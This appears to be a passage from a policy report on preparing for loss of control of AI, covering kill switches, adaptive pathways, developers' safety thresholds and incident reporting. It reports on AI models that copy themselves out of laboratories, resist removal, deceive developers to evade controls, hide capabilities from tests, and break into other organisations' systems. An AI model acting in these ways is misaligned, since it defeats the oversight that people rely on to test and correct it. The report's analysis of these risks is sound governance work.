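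Companies' own plans, such as OpenAI's new rule on pausing tests, deal mainly with systems the company still controls. Chatham House wants developers to build in circuit breakers, which stop particular dangerous outputs, and kill switches, which shut down the whole system. It also wants emergency channels connecting developers with governments and with suppliers such as energy and telecommunications companies.

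These measures could prevent an escape or shorten it. But once a copy is running on someone else's computers, the developer can no longer switch it off and cannot order a foreign cloud company to act. A developer may also hesitate to raise the alarm if that would frighten its customers or help a competitor. Governments therefore need their own plan even if every developer has a good one.

### Withstanding a catastrophe or preventing it

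General resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover from it, is attractive mainly because much of this work would also be useful in a flood, a war or an ordinary cyber attack. Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience at the centre of policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack after the email is sent, whichever model wrote it.

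Resilience also suits governments that do not expect to control AI development. Shaffer Shane told TIME that emergency preparedness means accepting that more dangerous models will be in wider use than one would like. Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), argues that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive national AI strategy. This argument may appeal to ministers who would otherwise reject the same measures for slowing industry.

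One objection to recovery plans is that some catastrophes may leave nothing to recover. Gruetzemacher's framework uses a definition of loss of control that includes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. Backup power and paper records are valuable if control can be regained, but otherwise they might only keep hospitals open for a few more weeks. The idea that a crisis will finally persuade governments to cooperate has the same weakness, because it assumes they will still be in charge afterwards.

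The choice between resilience and prevention can depend on a small chance that people cannot recover from losing control of AI. Suppose the chance of losing control is 1 per cent a year, and the loss is 100,000 units if people can recover and 10 million if they cannot. A resilience programme halves the damage, but only in the recoverable cases. A prevention programme costs the same and cuts the chance of losing control by a tenth.

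| Share of cases with no recovery | Saved by resilience | Saved by prevention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100 |
| 1 in 20 | 475 | 595 |
| 1 in 5 | 400 | 2,080 |

Prevention becomes the better choice once about 1 in 26 catastrophes would be unrecoverable. Nobody knows the true share, and this threshold assumes that an unrecoverable loss is a hundred times worse than a recoverable one. Someone who thinks prevention would cut the chance of catastrophe by only a hundredth would prefer it only if they put the share at about 1 in 3 or higher.

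Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that slow adoption should give people time to keep control, and that restricting who may develop powerful models would make society more fragile. Evidence of faster change could weaken the argument about time. The argument about restrictions is strongest against licences and bans. It is much weaker against protecting a model's weights from theft or isolating a test properly, because neither gives a few companies control of the technology.

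In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, nine of the 13 capabilities rated were useful in at least one scenario that did not threaten human existence. The other four, which were for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure, were useful only in existential scenarios. The ratings are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the method covers emergency response, so it cannot compare containing an escaped AI with preventing the escape. But if the pattern holds, a government that prepares only capabilities useful in many futures will lack those it needs most in the worst ones.

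A government could buy those tools separately, as insurance, and accept that they will probably sit unused. They would also have to be ready early, because cutting off an AI system's computing power works only while people can still find the computers and the companies that run them still obey.

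## How governments and developers decide in advance when to act

A government that wants to be able to cut off an escaped AI system has to pay for the means long before anyone is sure it will need them. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Officials may entrench a measure that doesn't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. They can ease the dilemma by deciding beforehand what evidence would be enough to act on and what they will then do.

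### What waiting is worth

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a powerful model so that anyone can download and run it. Publishing them would bring benefits of 100 units a year for two years. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model can copy itself and resist removal, in which case it would also cause a loss of 1,500 units in the second year. A year of testing would settle whether the model has this ability.

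| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish | | 0 |
| Publish now | 200 − (0.1 × 1,500) | 50 |
| Test for a year, then publish if safe | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |

An analyst who compared only the first two choices would approve publication. Waiting is better still, even though it gives up a year of benefits, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. If the company could withdraw the model after a year, before the harm occurred, publishing at once would gain 100 in the first year and an average of 90 in the second. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this effect in 1974. When people expect to learn more, an irreversible choice takes away their chance to use what they learn.

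Regulation can be irreversible too, so the argument for delaying publication can also support delaying regulation. Suppose the company has already published the model, and the government could make data centres install equipment that would prevent the whole loss, at an unrecoverable cost of 100 units. Ordering it now saves 150 on average, a net gain of 50. If the government waits for the test results and orders the equipment only if the model is dangerous, the average cost falls to 10 and the net gain rises to 140.

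However, the figure of 140 holds only if the equipment works as soon as the government orders it. If installation takes a year, an order placed after the test results comes too late to help, so the government should order now. Waiting is also worth nothing if the tests leave everyone as unsure as before.

### Pathways for a rising sea

Dutch planners face a slower version of this problem. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues set out a method for it and applied it to the Rhine delta:

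1. Planners state their goals and list the policies that could meet them.
2. For each policy, they work out the conditions in which it would stop meeting the goals.
3. They draw a map of which policies could take over at that point. It looks like a metro map, with policies as lines and switches as stations.
4. They choose a first policy that leaves good routes open.
5. They choose signposts to watch, and the readings at which they must start preparing to switch.

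Planners don't have to agree on when a policy will fail. A sea barrier that can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise reaches its limit at half a metre, whether that happens in 2060 or 2100.

The Maeslant barrier, for example, consists of two huge gates that close the waterway to Rotterdam during storm surges. As the sea rises, the gates will have to close more often and hold up more ships. Suppose this becomes unacceptable after a rise of 50 centimetres, the sea has risen by 20 so far, and a replacement would take 20 years. The planners must start on the replacement at

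limit − (yearly rise × lead time)

If the sea rises 1 centimetre a year, they need to act when it reaches 30 centimetres (50 − 20), which gives them ten more years. If it rises 2 centimetres a year, they needed to act at 10 centimetres (50 − 40), so they are already late. They therefore need to track how fast the sea is rising as well as how high it is.

Some Dutch policies are easy to adjust. The government adds sand to the coast regularly and can add more if the sea rises faster. It also plans to keep the winter level of the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, unchanged until 2050, while keeping the option to let it rise with the sea after that.

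*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that AI policymakers borrow from adaptive management in climate and environmental policy. A pathway for the self-copying system might begin like this, with invented lead times:

| Policy | Signpost | When it stops working | Next policy | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies check who their customers are | Models pass identity checks in tests | AI systems can rent computers without human help | A law making cloud companies find and delete copies | 18 months |
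| Cloud companies find and delete copies | Small models copy themselves to home devices in tests | Copies can survive outside data centres | Limits on publishing the weights of such models | 2 years |

The second switch would have to start well before its signpost appears, because limiting publication does not affect weights that are already public.

Rapid progress also leaves governments much less room for error in timing than they have with the sea. Suppose identity checks stop working once AI agents can complete tasks that take a person 64 hours, and agents can now manage eight-hour tasks. If the task length doubles every seven months, the government must start work on its law, which takes 18 months, when agents reach about 11 hours. If it doubles every four months, the government should have started at about three hours. A government that doesn't know which rate is right could begin drafting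 now, since drafting takes few resources and ministers can abandon the draft.

Sea level is also much easier to measure. Dutch planners can read a tide gauge, and the average sea level will not rise a metre overnight. AI has no agreed equivalent of the tide gauge, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* warns that a system's behaviour may change abruptly.

### If-then commitments

AI developers have adopted a simpler version of the same idea. Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if necessary. Such a promise has four parts. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes, they are:

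- **Condition:** with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal.
- **Test:** OpenAI's assessment of the model.
- **Measure:** safeguards during development, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard.
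- **Enforcer:** OpenAI.

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024) points out that developers need not believe major risks are imminent, only that certain situations would call for certain precautions. A sceptic who expects the condition never to be met gives up little by signing. The commitment becomes harder to keep when a model gets close to the threshold.

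### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, promising stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the policy pushed the company to build better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it switched those filters on in May 2025.

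Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's trials of how much models help experts with work relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic had set the threshold at a twofold improvement. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the true figure for Opus 4.5 could easily have been above or below the threshold. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful, perhaps because of chance or because it recognised the test.

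Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its own doubts weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. Longer laboratory studies did not help much, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the language that implied a pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some stronger ones, such as protecting model weights against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that one company could not meet the hardest requirements alone. It also promised regular reports on the risks from its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

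Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger burdensome requirements. They worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their own promises. Still, they prefer the change to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, and they note that an earlier footnote already let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, similarly writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although people easily got the impression that it had bound itself.

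This is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it weakens the case for relying on voluntary commitments. If a company may drop a promise whenever its rivals decline to make the same one, the promise is least reliable in a close race, when a government would most want the company to keep it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when Anthropic revised an earlier version in May 2025, nobody outside the company had the power to object or impose a penalty.

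Outsiders may not notice such changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, developers did not clearly identify 64 per cent of all material changes, and gave no indication of 30 per cent. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels after replacing a threshold that included an example figure, a doubling of research speed, with one that had no figure.

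The 75 per cent figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting them, weakenings make up slightly less than half of the changes. Language models also did much of the classification, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. The finding about disclosure is more useful to a regulator. California requires a developer to justify a material change within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice requires a note on how and why a framework changed, but neither requires a list of every commitment that changed, which Zhu proposes adding.

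### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the time, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), and its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold. By 27 October, OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, another model at the same level, to paying subscribers with the protections built for Astra.

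The threshold therefore had real effects, since OpenAI publicly announced that a model had crossed it and accepted extra costs. But it is hard to know how much of this came from the threshold, because the company was also responding to the July attack on Hugging Face, which had embarrassed it far more than any test result. OpenAI's rule required adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decided what was adequate, although some readers may have expected "Critical" to mean that a model would stay in the laboratory.

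Accounts also conflict over who was doing the assessing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* said OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a stricter process, in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Under a threshold, work continues until a test shows danger, so a model that scores 1.97 against a limit of 2 can proceed. A review handles such ambiguous evidence more cautiously, because the model waits until someone makes a good enough case that it is safe. However, OpenAI still judges that case.

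### The same model, different promises

Developers do not agree on which capabilities should trigger action. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three companies:

| Company | Condition for acting | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Harm |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | The model removes obstacles to attacks on a large scale | Capability |
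| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | The model can do the hardest parts of an attack without people | Capability |

A model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, because a capable model may add little harm if few people can use it. Anthropic had mentioned cyber attacks as a capability to watch but dropped them in February 2026, two months before one of its models first broke into another organisation.

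Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack as

attempts a year × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose there are 1,000 attempted attacks a year, each successful one costs £1 million, and a model raises the chance of success from 2 to 5 per cent. The model adds £30 million a year in expected damage. Regulators could set a limit on that figure for every company and let each choose how to stay below it.

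But this again requires the estimates that if-then commitments were supposed to avoid. Anterola and colleagues used their own illustrative guesses for some of the values in their cyber model. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any figure, since nobody has observed the number of biological attacks, their chance of success or the deaths they would cause.

### What triggers miss

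Triggers cover only dangers that someone has defined. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that developers write separate triggers for separate hazards. Their policies have no clear response to a model that copies itself out of the laboratory but fails to improve itself, or to a cyber attack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems.

Even a well-defined danger can get past its test. Suppose 10 per cent of new models are dangerous, a test catches 80 per cent of those, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. A model that passes still has a chance of being dangerous of

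(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3 per cent

If models learn to hide what they can do, so that the test catches only 40 per cent, the chance rises to about 6.6 per cent. The developer would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the risk had fallen.

Companies may also fail to act together because they don't know where the danger begins. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about a catastrophic threshold. The same could happen among five companies that would each lose 40 units in a disaster. If they know that 50 units of total safety spending will prevent it, and four have spent 10 each, the fifth should also spend 10 because doing so saves it 40. But if the required amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, each company's 10 units lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth only 4 to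 that company. None of them would spend the 10, although if all five did, each would cut its expected loss by 20.

A shared rule could help if somebody enforces it. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file what they will do in various emergencies. Some might also deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act. Nobody has tried this, and companies have reasons to keep their plans vague. Governments could also write commitments for themselves. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, discusses researchers' proposal for a blueprint that would match policy responses to possible conditions, such as a new capability or a proven harm.

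By December 2026, OpenAI's leaders were proposing common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to prove that it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI did not settle how the limits would be enforced, and its chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI has published.

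### Incident reports as a catch-all

Mandatory incident reporting can reveal dangers that no threshold covers, because the person reporting only has to notice that something went wrong. How much it reveals depends on what the law counts as an incident.

| Rule | Status | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
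| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Serious incidents, such as deaths or the disruption of essential services | Up to 15 days |

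In July 2026 an EU law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duty to report incidents involving those systems will have little practical effect until the rules apply. The postponement did not affect the separate duty of developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents. That duty matters more for loss of control.

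The EU code and SB 53 would treat an AI system that copied itself out of a laboratory without hurting anyone differently. Under the EU code, a model that copies its own weights out counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer has five days to make a first report. Under SB 53, the developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The developer might still have to report that the model had deceived it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify.

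A catch-all reporting requirement is much less useful if it covers only incidents that injure someone, since the most useful reports are about failures that have not yet hurt anyone. Legislators could instead require a report whenever an AI system acts outside the computers or permissions its developer gave it and affects someone other than the developer. Regulators would then need staff to read more reports, many of them routine. The rule would still depend on the developer noticing the incident, and a report would come too late if the first incident were already beyond control.

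Reports could also trigger the next step on a pathway. For instance, a government might decide to start drafting its law on cloud companies if three developers report within a year that their models have broken into other people's systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would have met that condition in the summer of 2026, and no government would have had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.
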